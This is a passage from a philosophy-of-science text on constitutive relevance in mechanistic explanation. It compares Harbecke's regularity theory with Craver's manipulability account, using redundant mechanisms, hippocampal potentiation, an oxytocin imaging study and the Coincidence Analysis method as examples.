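Of the ten states in which the alarm responds, removing A or B stops the response in only two, and removing C stops it in six. In the other two, states 1 and 2, removing any single part does not stop it.

A manipulability theorist can still establish that A is relevant by varying the conditions. If the engineer first switches C off, switching A off makes a difference. She can also start in state 1 and remove A and C together, which stops the response, although removing either alone does not. She has to check that no smaller removal would have been enough, because removing A, C and D also stops the response even though D contributes nothing. From state 1, the smallest removals that stop the response are A with C and B with C, and together these include all and only the constituents.

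This method works for any device whose parts can be switched on and off independently, provided that switching a part on never prevents the phenomenon. If one switches off everything outside a minimal sufficient set that contains A, the phenomenon still occurs. Switching off A as well stops it, because the rest of the set is not sufficient.

However, Craver's bottom-up clause applies only under the conditions the explanation is about. If someone asks how the device responds when C is working normally, A fails the bottom-up test. If A also comes on whenever the alarm responds, A looks just like a sterile effect, such as the warmth inside the calculator. The manipulability theorist therefore needs a reason to include conditions in which C is off.

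Craver and colleagues accept that a constituent may fail such a test. Their example, as Baumgartner and Casini report it, is a person's two kidneys, each of which can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma on its own. Removing one kidney has no effect because the other compensates. Craver and colleagues still count both kidneys as relevant, and conclude that passing their revised experimental tests is sufficient for relevance but not necessary.

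Regularity theorists also need cases in which C is off. In the difference-making pairs that Baumgartner and Falk require, the alternative conditions must be absent, so the pairs for A are states 3 with 11 and 4 with 12. If states 3 and 4, in which the device responds with C off, never occurred, the device would respond exactly when C was on. A ∧ B would still be a minimal sufficient condition, but it would be a superfluous disjunct, so A and B would not count as constituents. For kidneys, people who have lost one provide the necessary cases. For a redundant mechanism that has never worked alone, regularity theorists would have to rely on laws or counterfactuals, as with the warm calculator.

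### Three receptors that can replace each other

Wallis, Irvine and colleagues (2015), in *An interchangeable role for kainate and metabotropic glutamate receptors*, found a real case of this kind in the rat hippocampus. They stimulated the fibres that lead into the region CA3 in anaesthetized rats and measured long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of synapses, 90 minutes later. They had already blocked the NMDA receptors, so these could not be responsible. They then blocked three other receptors, called mGlu1, mGlu5 and the kainate receptor, in every combination. The table gives the response as a percentage of its size before the stimulation, so 100 means no potentiation:

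| Receptors blocked | Response (%) |
|---|---|
| none of the three | 155 |
| mGlu1 | 137 |
| mGlu5 | 168 |
| kainate | 159 |
| mGlu1 and mGlu5 | 155 |
| mGlu1 and kainate | 145 |
| mGlu5 and kainate | 162 |
| all three | 107 |

(These are the results with one of the two kainate blockers that they used. With the other, blocking all three left the response at 120 per cent.)

If potentiation is either on or off, it occurs in seven of the eight combinations and fails only when all three receptors are blocked. The minimal theory is a disjunction of the three receptors, each sufficient on its own given the stimulation. Each receptor is decisive in only one of the seven, where the other two are blocked. A researcher who blocked one receptor at a time would have found no constituents.

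Most of the groups contained only four or five rats, so a modest reduction could have gone unnoticed. Wallis and colleagues infer that the stimulation normally activates all three receptors, which would make this simultaneous redundancy. That is the more natural reading, since all three receptors respond to glutamate, which the stimulated fibres release. But the blocking experiments would have given the same results if one receptor took over only when the others failed.

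Earlier studies of brain slices produced conflicting evidence about whether these receptors matter, and Wallis and colleagues think different experimental conditions may partly explain the conflict. In one slice study, doubling the calcium concentration around the cells removed the need for the kainate receptor. Researchers working at different concentrations could have reported their results correctly and still disagreed about whether the receptor is relevant.

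### Couch's kidneys

Couch discusses kidneys as an objection to his own definition. Suppose one kidney filters a certain quantity of blood, and the other could have done this in addition to its own work if the first had failed. The first kidney then seems not to have been necessary for the filtering, although Couch says that components are necessary in the circumstances.

Couch replies with Mackie's distinction between a broad and a narrow sense of "necessary". Suppose someone flips a switch and the lights come on. The flip was not necessary in the broad sense, because a current applied directly to the wires would have had the same effect. But it was indispensable in the actual sequence of events, which makes it necessary in the narrow sense. Couch means "necessary in the circumstances" in this narrow sense, so the first kidney was necessary because it did this filtering on this occasion.

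The reply works for backups but not for simultaneous redundancy. If C is a backup that did not start, C is off in the actual sequence, and without A the alarm would not have responded in that sequence. In state 1, however, C was actually active. If we hold C's activity fixed and remove A, the alarm still responds, so A was not necessary even in the narrower sense.

In the kidney case, Couch avoids this result by describing the capacity as the filtering done by that kidney. Filtering comes in quantities, so one can assign each kidney its own share. But the alarm gives a single response, which can't be divided into a share for A and B and a share for C. Mentioning a part in the description of the phenomenon also makes it too easy for that part to count as necessary. Even the idle part D is necessary for "the response that occurs while D is active".

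Couch would do better to give up the claim about necessity and rely on his definition, which requires only that a part be non-redundant in a sufficient mechanism. In state 1, A is non-redundant in the set A ∧ B, and that set is present and active. But Couch can then no longer speak of *the* mechanism of a response. In his own example, he removes an idle part from ABCD and calls what is left the mechanism. Removing surplus parts from state 1 of the alarm leaves either A and B together or C alone, depending on which part is removed first. The response therefore has two mechanisms on that occasion, which Couch's definition permits.

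### Any ten of twenty

Redundancy becomes much more extensive when many parts do the same job. Imagine a device with twenty identical relays that sends a signal exactly when at least ten of them are closed. Any ten closed relays guarantee the signal and nine do not, so every set of ten is a minimal sufficient condition. The number of such sets is

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

No disjunct is superfluous, because each is the only one that covers the state in which exactly its own ten relays are closed. The minimal theory has 184,756 disjuncts of ten letters each. Every relay appears in half of them, so every relay is a constituent.

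A given relay is decisive only when exactly nine of the other nineteen are closed. If each relay is independently open or closed with even odds, the probability of this is

92,378 / 2¹⁹ ≈ 0.176

or about 17.6 per cent. The device sends its signal in 616,666 of its 1,048,576 states, and in about 70 per cent of those no single removal would stop it. With all twenty relays closed, an experimenter would have to remove eleven.

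The theory counts all twenty relays as constituents. One might object that this is too many, since removing a relay usually makes no difference. But the relays are identical, so any account that goes by what a part does must count either all of them or none. A signal that depends on relays surely has some of them as constituents, so the account must count all twenty. When fifteen are closed, the signal has five more than it needs, but no particular five are the surplus ones.

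Symmetry doesn't help when the parts are unequal. If we add a part Z that, together with relays 1 to 9, guarantees the signal, then switching Z on or off affects the signal only when those nine relays are closed and the other eleven are open. That is one of the relays' 1,048,576 possible settings. The definition still treats Z as a constituent on the same terms as relay 1, without ranking them. Counting minimal sufficient conditions wouldn't rank parts reliably either. In the alarm, A and C each appear in one condition, but removing C stops the response in three times as many states as removing A does.

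A regularity theorist can reply that the definition is supposed to identify the parts that contribute, and that how much they contribute is a separate question. One could answer that question by calculating how often each part is decisive, as political scientists do when they use the Banzhaf index to measure a voter's power in a committee. But this requires probabilities, which the definition does not include, and the results depend heavily on them. If each relay is closed 90 per cent of the time instead of half the time, the probability that a given relay is decisive falls from 17.6 per cent to about 1 in 280,000. A researcher who wants to know which parts of a working system to study first will learn little from a list that includes both Z and relay 1.

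### When is a phenomenon identical with its mechanism?

Harbecke uses alternative conditions to decide whether a phenomenon reduces to its mechanism. Without part C, the alarm's response would have A ∧ B as its only minimal sufficient condition, and he would identify the response with A ∧ B if they occupied the same region. With C in the device, the response guarantees neither A ∧ B nor C, so he identifies it with neither.

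Molina Marchese sees mechanisms and reduction as more closely connected, and holds in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations* that breaking a phenomenon down into constituent parts and their activities provides the identities that mechanistic explanations need. On Harbecke's criterion, this breakdown provides them only if the phenomenon has no alternative mechanism. A single alternative would refute an identity claim, so confirming one requires ruling out every alternative.

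The response always occurs together with the whole disjunction (A ∧ B) ∨ C, and Harbecke accepts lawful coincidence as sufficient for identity. His types are sets of regions, and combining two such sets gives another set. To avoid identifying the response with the disjunction, he again has to rely on his restriction to specific entities engaged in specific activities, since "A and B are active or C is active" does not describe one specific activity. Without that restriction, every phenomenon with a complete minimal theory would be identical with its mechanisms taken together, provided the regions matched, and multiple realization would not prevent reduction.

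The number of disjuncts also depends on how finely researchers describe the parts. The potentiation that Wallis and colleagues studied has three alternative conditions if researchers list the receptors separately, but only one if a single factor stands for "at least one of these glutamate receptors is active". Couch points out that any claim about multiple realization requires criteria for when two mechanisms belong to the same kind. His definition provides part of the answer. Differences in irrelevant parts don't matter, so two alarms that differ only in D have the same mechanism. But the definition does not specify how different two relevant parts must be to count as different kinds.

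### Potentiation without NMDA receptors

Harbecke's own example of an alternative mechanism is long-term potentiation that does not require NMDA receptors. The study he cites is about CA1, not CA3, but experiments by Wallis and colleagues show that such potentiation also occurs in CA3. The mechanisms do not divide neatly by region. Grover and Teyler (1992), in *N-methyl-d-aspartate receptor-independent long-term potentiation in area CA1 of rat hippocampus*, write that strong stimulation of the fibres leading into CA1 can produce both the form that requires NMDA receptors and the form that does not.

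In the form of long-term potentiation (LTP) that doesn't depend on NMDA receptors, calcium enters the cell through voltage-dependent channels. Morgan and Teyler (1999), in *VDCCs and NMDARs underlie two forms of LTP in CA1 hippocampus*, report that in slices of CA1, blocking either the NMDA receptors or these calcium channels makes the potentiation smaller, and blocking both prevents it completely.

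Whether the two routes are redundant depends on what counts as potentiation. If any lasting increase counts, each route is sufficient, and the minimal theory is N ∨ V, with N for the NMDA receptors and V for the calcium channels. If only a full-sized increase counts, both are necessary, and the theory is N ∧ V. With only that one condition, and leaving aside the other constituents and the regions, Harbecke would have to identify potentiation with N ∧ V. Whether potentiation reduces to its mechanism therefore depends on the threshold a researcher chooses for calling it "on", which is a serious weakness in a criterion that is supposed to depend on what the world is like.

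Experiments of this kind also require removing the part completely. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* warns that some experiments on potentiation without NMDA receptors used too low a dose of the blocker. If some receptors were still working, the remaining potentiation would not show that another mechanism exists. The dose matters less when blocking calcium channels stops the remaining potentiation. According to *Ionotropic Glutamate Receptors and Voltage-Gated Ca2+ Channels in Long-Term Potentiation*, stimulating CA1 at 200 pulses per second produces potentiation that persists with an NMDA blocker but not with a calcium-channel blocker.

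The calcium channels can work without the NMDA receptors, but it is not clear that they serve as a backup. As rats age, potentiation through the channels increases and potentiation through the receptors declines. *Increase in activin A may counteract decline in synaptic plasticity with age* leaves open whether the increase compensates for the decline. If it does, the channels take over across much of a rat's lifetime, so a researcher who blocked the receptors in a young rat for an afternoon would not see it happen.

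Researchers could also avoid multiple realization by dividing the phenomenon. Morgan and Teyler's title refers to two forms of potentiation, and if these are two phenomena, each may have a single mechanism and be identical with it. Some evidence supports dividing them. The form that does not require NMDA receptors seems to start later, although Grover and Teyler attribute part of the delay to a temporary weakening of the synapses. They also found that inducing this form through one set of fibres prevents researchers from inducing it later through another. The two forms depend on different enzymes inside the cell.

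On the other hand, both forms strengthen synapses, which is why neuroscientists interested in memory study them. If every difference in mechanism were a reason to divide a phenomenon, no phenomenon would have two mechanisms, and Harbecke's criterion would always yield an identity. The criterion is informative only if researchers decide what counts as one phenomenon before they look at its mechanisms, for instance by how long the strengthening lasts and which synapses it affects.

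## Inferring constituents from data

With a complete and correct table of a system's states, as for the alarm device, finding a minimal theory is routine. Researchers usually have only a few observations, some of them wrong, and they don't know the wiring. Harbecke has therefore proposed rules for inferring constituents from experiments. He adapts John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which compares a case in which something happens with an otherwise similar case in which it doesn't. The rules have three premises:

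1. If a complete constitutive condition occurs, the phenomenon occurs (determination). If no such condition occurs, the phenomenon doesn't occur either (dependence).
2. The compared cases do not differ in untested factors that would affect the result (homogeneity).
3. The phenomenon P has some constitutive conditions, X ∨ Y ⇒c P, though nobody needs to know yet what X and Y contain.

### Testing one part or two

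Suppose an engineer who has never seen the alarm's wiring observes a response with A, B and D on and C off (state 3). She switches A off and the response stops (state 11). State 3 must contain a complete condition of the response, by dependence, and state 11 must contain none, by determination. So the condition in state 3 includes something missing in state 11, and by homogeneity that can only be A. She can now replace her open hypothesis with (A ∧ X₁) ∨ Y₁ ⇒c P, provided that A's activity also takes place within the response.

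The inference goes wrong if homogeneity fails. Suppose she switches off D in state 3 and B happens to break at the same moment. The device is now in state 8 and the response has stopped, so she wrongly concludes that D, which is idle, contributed to the response.

To test two parts together, she needs all four combinations of on and off, with everything else constant. Harbecke calls this a test-of-four. Some of the possible results, with F and G as the tested parts, are:

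| Both on | Only F on | Only G on | Both off | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | – | – | F and G belong to the same condition |
| P | P | P | – | F and G belong to different conditions |
| P | P | – | – | F belongs to a condition; nothing follows about G |
| P | P | P | P | nothing follows about either |

The alarm gives all four results. Testing A and B with C off gives the first row, and testing A and C with B on gives the second. Testing A and D with B on and C off gives the third. Testing A and B with C on gives the last row, even though both parts are constituents. So a test can show that a part is relevant, but a test without an effect doesn't show that the part is irrelevant.

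### The oxytocin study

Harbecke illustrates the single test with a brain-scanning study by Domes, Heinrichs and colleagues (2007), *Oxytocin Attenuates Amygdala Responses to Emotional Faces Regardless of Valence*. As he describes it, one group inhaled oxytocin 45 minutes before the scan and another inhaled a placebo. The amygdala activation relevant to empathy and trust occurred only in the people with more oxytocin. He infers that oxytocin activity partly constitutes this activation.

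The study had a different design and the opposite result. Thirteen healthy men each took part twice, a week apart, once with 24 international units of oxytocin and once with a placebo. In the scanner they looked at faces and judged whether each was male or female. The values below show how much more strongly the right amygdala responded to emotional faces than to neutral ones:

| Faces | Placebo | Oxytocin |
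|---|---|---|
| fearful | 5.13 | −1.87 |
| angry | 8.03 | 0.11 |
| happy | 4.87 | −1.90 |

All three placebo values were statistically significant and none of the oxytocin values were, so the activation disappeared with the added oxytocin. In the left amygdala, however, the two sessions did not differ significantly. Other studies mostly had similar results. The review *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role* found reduced amygdala activity under oxytocin in five of six scanning studies.

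Applied to the actual result, Harbecke's premises imply that the condition present under placebo included something missing under oxytocin. The only candidate is the absence of the extra oxytocin. But an absence can't be a constituent on his theory, which restricts constituents to entities engaged in an activity. He could instead treat the *weakened* response as the phenomenon and oxytocin activity as one of its constituents. Domes and colleagues speculate that a weaker response reflects less uncertainty about what a social cue predicts, which might make people readier to approach others. They call this "a hypothesis for future research". If they are right, an explanation of conformity would have to involve reduced amygdala activity rather than increased activity.

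The study also did not measure empathy or trust. The men judged the sex of the faces correctly 99.6 per cent of the time, and the drug did not affect their accuracy. The claim that oxytocin increases trust comes from other experiments and has not replicated well. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* describes a 2015 review that counted six failed replications. It also describes a large preregistered replication whose investigators concluded in 2020 that the simple form of the claim "can no longer be endorsed".

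Testing the same men twice makes homogeneity more plausible than comparing two groups would, because each man serves as his own control. But a nasal spray also acts outside the amygdala. An exploratory whole-brain analysis found less activity under oxytocin in frontal and temporal areas and the brainstem, so the amygdala's response may have weakened because something else changed first.

Background factors may even reverse the effect. *The effect of intranasal oxytocin on neural response to facial emotions* lists a 2010 study of sixteen women by Domes and colleagues in which oxytocin *increased* the left amygdala's response to fearful faces. These women rated the emotions explicitly, so the two studies differed in both sex and task, and we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

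The data also don't fit Harbecke's yes-or-no form. His test requires the phenomenon to be absent in one of the two cases, but in a sample of thirteen, a value that doesn't differ significantly from zero may not actually be zero. Although the study is good evidence that oxytocin affects the amygdala, it is a poor example of a constitutive difference test.

### Parts that cause one another

Testing n parts together requires every combination of their presence and absence, which is 2ⁿ cases. Needing so many cases is inconvenient, but the test also faces an objection in principle, because some combinations never occur if one part acts on another. *Constitutive Inference and the Problem of a Complete Variation of Factors* traces this objection to Mill's method.

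Consider a version of the alarm in which A and B act through a relay R, as in an earlier example, and A also lights a small lamp L inside the casing:

- A and B together close R.
- A lights L.
- The device responds if R is closed or C is on.

Nothing depends on the lamp. A, B and the relay R have eight logically possible combinations, but only four occur, because R is closed exactly when A and B are both on. The engineer could force R closed while A is off, but the alarm would then respond anyway, and A would look irrelevant.

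Harbecke answers that researchers should test only sets of parts that satisfy "independent instantiability", which means that no part in the set is a causal descendant of another. Such a set is either one of his mechanism slices or a collection of parts that are causally unconnected. The method first finds the largest sets of this kind, to which one can't add another part without breaking the rule. For this device they are {A, B, C}, {B, C, L} and {C, L, R}. It then runs difference tests on each:

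| Set tested | Held constant | Conditions found |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | nothing further | A ∧ B; C |
| B, C, L | A on | B (given A); C |
| C, L, R | A and B on | R (given A and B); C |

A, B, C and R are constituents, and L is not. Harbecke gets the corresponding result for a larger structure with seven parts, one of which is a dead end.

However, the engineer can't exclude the lamp just by watching the device. Without interference, L is on exactly when A is on, so B ∧ L predicts the response as well as A ∧ B does. The warmth in the disposable-battery calculator poses the same problem. To exclude the lamp, she has to cut its wire while A is running. Harbecke says in a footnote that the tests must change such parts directly and not through their common cause.

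He considers two structures that might mislead the method. One is the dead end, and the other is a causal chain that runs through the same place as the phenomenon without affecting it. He claims without proof that no other kind of structure could lead to a false inference. A standing condition such as the alarm's battery would also pass the tests, since removing it stops the response. Similarly, a blood supply can satisfy his definition.

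### Is the method redundant?

To form these sets, the engineer must already know which parts act on which. Critics, including Baumgartner, Casini and Gebharter, have objected that this makes the method redundant. If she knows the whole causal structure, including which parts affect the device's output, and that these parts are active inside the device while it responds, she already knows the constituents.

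Harbecke accepts this when causal knowledge is complete, but replies that researchers almost never have such knowledge. His method requires much less. To test A, B and C, the engineer only has to know that none of them acts on another. She needn't know that A and B work through a relay, or even that there is one. To test a single part, she needs no prior causal knowledge.

He also blames the redundancy on the assumption that researchers detect a phenomenon only through its output, as psychologists detect a tendency to conform only through behaviour. If they could observe the phenomenon directly, he says, constitutive tests would always be informative and wouldn't have to be restricted to independent parts. That last claim seems too strong, because the engineer can observe the alarm's response, but A and B still never occur together with an open relay unless she interferes.

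The critics can also ask why a researcher shouldn't just look for causes of the output instead of constituents. Harbecke answers that constituents are often too fine-grained to be causes of the output, but, as an earlier section argued, this answer presupposes the distinction between causes and constituents that it is meant to support. The critics seem to be right at least about the experiments, since switching off A and watching what happens is the same procedure whether one is looking for causes or constituents. Only the additional information about where A is and when it is active makes the result a conclusion about constitution.

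Another version of the objection concerns fat-handed interventions. Suppose the engineer switches the lamp off and the response stops because her screwdriver also touched B. She might conclude that the lamp is a constituent. Harbecke replies that, by his first premise, the response can't stop unless some real constituent has changed, so homogeneity has failed and the method permits no conclusion. This is correct, but an engineer who doesn't yet know that the lamp is a dead end can't tell that homogeneity has failed. Harbecke regards this as a practical problem that any experimental method faces rather than a flaw in the theory.

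### Coincidence Analysis

Difference tests require complete, error-free tables for the parts under test. Coincidence Analysis (CNA) is a method for larger and messier data. In *cna*, the guide to their software package of that name, Baumgartner and Ambühl present CNA as a way of finding causes and define causation using a modern descendant of Mackie's theory.

The usual statistical methods look for correlations between pairs of factors, which can miss causes that work only in combination. Baumgartner and Ambühl give the example of a theory that people become fully absorbed in an activity when their skills and the challenge are both high or both low. If all four combinations are equally common, neither skill nor challenge is correlated with absorption, although together they determine it completely. A method that can find such a pattern has to test whole formulas. Four on/off factors allow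 65,536 different Boolean functions, and five allow about 4.3 billion.

CNA cuts the search down by starting with the simplest conditions:

1. The user can specify which factors are possible outcomes and rule out some factors as causes of others.
2. The program checks whether each single factor is sufficient for the outcome, then each pair, then each set of three, and so on. Once a condition passes, the program doesn't test longer conditions that contain it. Every condition that passes is therefore minimal.
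3. It checks whether any single one of these minimal sufficient conditions is also necessary, then joins them with "or" in pairs, threes and so on, again ignoring any longer disjunction that contains one that has passed.
4. If there are several outcomes, it combines their formulas and removes those that are structurally redundant.

(The deletion procedure described earlier instead starts with full descriptions and removes parts of them.) Users can also limit the length of the formulas to save time.

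Real data rarely contain strictly sufficient or necessary conditions, so the program measures how close a condition comes. Let M be a condition, P the outcome, and n(…) the number of recorded cases in which the expression in brackets holds. Then

consistency = n(M ∧ P) / n(M)

coverage = n(M ∧ P) / n(P)

Consistency measures sufficiency as the share of cases with M that also have P. Coverage measures necessity as the share of cases with P that also have M. A value of 1 means strict sufficiency or necessity, respectively. The user sets a threshold for each measure, and the program treats any condition that reaches it as sufficient or necessary.

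### One wrong record

Suppose that the engineer records each of the original alarm's sixteen states once, but mistakenly writes "no response" for state 4, in which A and B are on and C and D are off. Her table contains nine responses instead of ten:

| Condition | Records in which it holds | Of these, with a response | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 0.625 |
| A ∧ B | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
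| A ∧ D | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| B ∧ D | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| A ∧ B ∧ D | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 1 |

With both thresholds at 1, A ∧ B is no longer sufficient, but A ∧ B ∧ D is. CNA returns

P ↔ (A ∧ B ∧ D) ∨ C

which has perfect consistency and coverage and wrongly includes the idle part. This is a case of overfitting, in which a formula fits an error in the data as if it were part of the system. The perfect scores give no hint of it.

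Lowering the consistency threshold to 0.75 lets A ∧ B back in, but it also admits A ∧ D and B ∧ D. If the coverage threshold stays at 1, three models now fit equally well:

(A ∧ B) ∨ C

(A ∧ D) ∨ C

(B ∧ D) ∨ C

Each model has a consistency of 9/10 and a coverage of 1, and one of them is the true model. According to the faulty record, when C is off the device responds only if A, B and D are all on. A, B and D therefore play exactly the same role in the table, and no measure of fit can distinguish them. If the engineer knows from elsewhere that D isn't connected to anything, she can exclude D, which leaves the true model.

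If she lowers the coverage threshold to 0.75 as well, CNA returns only C, which covers eight of the nine recorded responses. C is a constituent, so the result is correct, but it omits A and B.

More data help more than lower thresholds do. Suppose she records every state twice and makes the same mistake only once. A ∧ B now has a consistency of 7/8 = 0.875, while A ∧ D and B ∧ D stay at 0.75. With thresholds of 0.8 for consistency and 1 for coverage, the true model is the only result. With both thresholds at 1, CNA finds no model, because the two records of state 4 contradict each other. This is better than returning a wrong model, as it did before.

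### Better measures and graded data

Baumgartner and Ambühl suggest thresholds of 0.8 or 0.75 for both measures when the user doesn't want to compare many settings. Either choice would return C alone on both of the engineer's faulty tables. They also describe repeating the analysis at many thresholds between 0.7 and 1 and preferring the model that most often contains, or is contained in, the other models found. On the table with sixteen records, the model C and the wrong model with A ∧ B ∧ D would both do better than the true one, because each contains or is contained in every other model, whereas the true model has no such relation to the two it ties with. One shouldn't expect much from any such procedure with so little data, but the example shows that a stable result can be wrong.

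Consistency is misleading when the outcome is common, because even an unrelated factor then has high consistency. In the correct alarm table, the response occurs in 10 of 16 states (62.5 per cent), and the idle part D has the same consistency, 5/8. In a device that responds 80 per cent of the time, an idle part would reach a consistency threshold of 0.8. Coverage is misleading in a similar way when the condition is common.

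Version 4.0 of the package therefore added six measures, three for sufficiency and three for necessity. One of them, prevalence-adjusted consistency, gives more weight to exceptions when the outcome is common:

n(M ∧ P) / [n(M ∧ P) + (n(P) / n(¬P)) × n(M ∧ ¬P)]

For part D this comes to 5 / (5 + (10/6) × 3) = 0.5, the value that an unrelated factor always gets, however common the outcome is. Baumgartner and Ambühl report that combining this measure with an adjusted version of coverage gives the most reliable results for on/off data, although all combinations do about equally well if the outcome occurs in 30 to 70 per cent of cases. The adjusted measures would not have helped the engineer choose between the three tied models, which get identical scores on these too.

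The package can also handle graded data, such as the amygdala responses, by giving each factor a value between 0 and 1. "Not A" is 1 minus the value of A, "A and B" is the lower of the two values, and "A or B" is the higher. Consistency becomes the lower of the M and P values in each case, summed over all cases and divided by the sum of the M values. Researchers then don't have to classify each brain response as "on" or "off", but they still have to decide which measured values count as fully present or fully absent, and the amygdala data don't determine this.

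The theory behind CNA remains deterministic. If A and B set off the alarm only nine times out of ten, a threshold of 0.9 will usually let the program find them. Baumgartner and Ambühl would attribute the tenth case to some uncontrolled factor. The threshold makes the method usable on statistical data but leaves open whether a part can contribute to a phenomenon by chance.

### How well does it work?

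Nobody knows the true structure behind most real data, so the developers test CNA on simulated data. They draw a formula at random, generate the cases it allows, remove some, add others that contradict the formula, and check what the program returns. Their sample test removes 20 per cent of the possible configurations and adds 10 per cent noise. Baumgartner and Ambühl note that CNA passes in some runs and fails in others, so estimating its error rate requires many runs under varying conditions.

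They count a result as error-free if it contains no false causal claim, so returning no model also counts. Their stricter standard, correctness, requires at least one returned model to make only true claims. They give completeness lower priority because real data seldom contain enough evidence for the full structure. By these criteria, returning only C for the alarm is a success, and so is returning the three tied models, because one of them is true. Both results may be less useful to a researcher who wants a list of constituents.

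On one simulated data set with 50 factors, 1,191 cases and 20 per cent noise, CNA recovered the whole structure in under 20 seconds. With a tighter limit on the length of formulas, it took less than a second but found only half of the structure. These results are impressive for such noisy data, but a single example that comes with the package does not show how often the method succeeds.

Many more models can fit a published data set. For one such data set, CNA finds 416 models that fit equally well, and 2,860 if the maximum length of a condition is raised from three factors to four. According to Baumgartner and Ambühl, a result with that many models is no more informative than no result if the models have little in common. They recommend that when there are only a few models, researchers report them all and draw conclusions from what the models share, such as C in the three alarm models.

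### From causes to constituents

CNA is a tool for finding causes, but its search uses only patterns of co-occurrence. Baumgartner and Ambühl write that such patterns "carry no causal connotations whatsoever". The causal reading comes from further assumptions, including a causal form of homogeneity, which they define as requiring unmeasured causes of the outcome to stay constant across all the recorded cases unless they act through the measured factors. With different assumptions, the same formula could describe constitution. If the letters stand for the parts of one slice and the outcome is the phenomenon, the table has the same form as a table of causes and an effect. The single-outcome simulations are therefore also evidence about how well CNA finds the minimal theory of a phenomenon.

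But a minimal theory is only part of Harbecke's definition. CNA can't distinguish a trigger from a constituent, so the user has to check the parthood clause separately and leave out anything that fails it. She should also specify the phenomenon as the only outcome, or the program may look for formulas in which the whole device's response helps bring about a part's activity.

Tied models also have to be read differently. Baumgartner and Ambühl interpret a list of models as alternatives that the data can't decide between. That is appropriate for the engineer's faulty table. But suppose she puts A, B, C and the relay R into one correct table. CNA will find both of the response's minimal theories, (A ∧ B) ∨ C and R ∨ C. As causal models, they conflict over whether A and B bring about the response through the relay or along some other path. As claims about constitution, both are true, because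 they describe different slices. Treating them as rivals and keeping the shorter one would drop two genuine constituents. To avoid this, a researcher can run CNA on each slice separately, as Harbecke does with his difference tests, but then she again needs to know beforehand which parts act on which.

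## Whether regularity and manipulability accounts compete

Harbecke defines constitution with minimal sufficient conditions and then recommends experiments for finding them. Craver described experiments for finding constituents in 2007 and, on his own account, left the definition open. Put like that, the two approaches hardly seem to disagree. Whether they do depends on which question one is asking:

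- What is constitution?
- What counts as evidence that a part is a constituent?
- Which parts should an explanation list?

Craver and colleagues blame much of the dispute on critics who confuse questions about meaning, evidence and the world. The question of which components an explanation should include comes from Craver's 2007 book, where he held that a good explanation describes all and only the relevant components.

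The answers can differ for the same part. C is a constituent of the alarm's response, but an engineer explaining why the alarm responded last night, when A and B were on and C was off, can leave C out. A mechanic explaining why a bicycle won't move will mention a broken bottom bracket, whether or not the bracket is a constituent of the bicycle's movement.

### Regularities define, manipulations test

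The alarm table makes it easy to argue that the regularity and manipulability accounts are compatible. When the engineer switches A off with B on and C off, she takes the device from state 3 to state 11. Those two states are also a difference-making pair, which keeps A in the minimal theory. A successful bottom-up experiment therefore produces the evidence that the regularity definition requires.

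Experimenters can in turn use the definition to interpret their results. Removing one kidney, for example, does not change the concentration of the blood plasma. Without a definition, an experimenter has no principled way to decide whether this counts against the kidney's constitutive relevance. But each kidney may belong to its own sufficient condition, and an experimenter who knows this will expect the result.

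The accounts also differ in scope. Harbecke starts from types, whereas Craver and colleagues define relevance for particular events and say that their account still has to be extended to types. They call INUS conditions a "particularly promising" way to extend it, because the idea fits multiple realization and may help with redundant mechanisms. But they add that nobody has yet shown how to combine INUS conditions with their account.

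### Why the peace may not last

Experiments can test a regularity theorist's definition of constitutive relevance only if their results match it, and sometimes they don't. In the disposable-battery calculator, warmth belongs to a minimal theory of the adding, but an experimenter who warmed the calculator with a hairdryer would reject warmth as a constituent. A regularity theorist who counts only actual cases has to call her result misleading, so he can't also recommend her method as the test for his definition. If he adds laws or counterfactuals, his definition agrees with her result, but it now depends on what would happen if someone warmed the calculator, which is the manipulability theorist's idea.

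Besides, since 2021 Craver's side has had its own definition of constitutive relevance, causal betweenness, which can be stated without mentioning sufficient conditions. Two definitions of the same relation compete if they disagree about whether any part is relevant.

### Does homogeneity answer the fat-handedness objection?

In response to the fat-handedness objection, Harbecke argued that a manipulation which also changes an untested constituent violates homogeneity, so his method permits no conclusion from it.

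Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), raise an objection that applies even when homogeneity holds. Suppose that switching off a candidate component, A, also stops the response. A does not cause the response, because constitution is not causation, so the manipulation must reach the two along separate causal paths. But then the manipulation by itself accounts for both changes, and a model with a constitutive link between A and the response predicts the same data as a model with only the two causal paths. They say an ideal experiment can settle whether one thing causes another, because one can change a cause without separately changing its effect, but that no such experiment is possible for constitution.

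This seems too strong as an objection to Harbecke. In the model without the constitutive link, the response stopped although none of its constituents changed. Harbecke's premise of determination and dependence rules that out, and so does the supervenience thesis that Baumgartner and Casini themselves accept, that a phenomenon never changes without a change in a constituent. If homogeneity guarantees that nothing else relevant changed, A has to be the constituent. Baumgartner and Casini allow the causal experimenter a parallel premise, that effects don't change without a cause, so it would be unfair to deny Harbecke his.

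His inference is stronger, but it needs premises that are harder to establish. The engineer can't learn from any experiment on A that she has listed the right kind of parts or that everything else stayed the same. Strictly speaking, everything else rarely does. In the version of the alarm with a relay, switching off A also opens the relay, an untested constituent, and the open relay might be all that matters.

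Harbecke has to exempt changes that run through the tested part. The exemption causes no problem for A, which belongs to a slice of its own, but it also counts a rat's blood supply as constitutively relevant, since cutting it off changes the receptors. His reply does not remove the difficulty, but turns it into one that a researcher can work on by finding out which other parts changed and why.

### Causal betweenness and matched experiments

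Craver and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by redefining the phenomenon. In 2021 they define it as a process that begins with an input and ends with an output, rather than as the activity of a whole system S, as in the 2007 account. One reason they give is that some mechanisms, such as the erosion of a riverbank, have no well-defined object that performs them. A constituent is then anything causally between the input and the output, meaning that the input helps produce the part's activity, which in turn helps produce the output.

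Their example is the roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. The touch is the input and the backing up is the output. To establish that a certain touch-sensitive neuron is a constituent, it is enough to get the following results, which they call matched interlevel experiments:

- **Inhibition:** the experimenter touches the head while keeping the neuron from firing, and the worm does not back up, or does so differently.
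- **Stimulation:** she makes the neuron fire with an electric current, and the worm backs up.
- **Activation:** she touches the head, and the neuron fires as the worm backs up.
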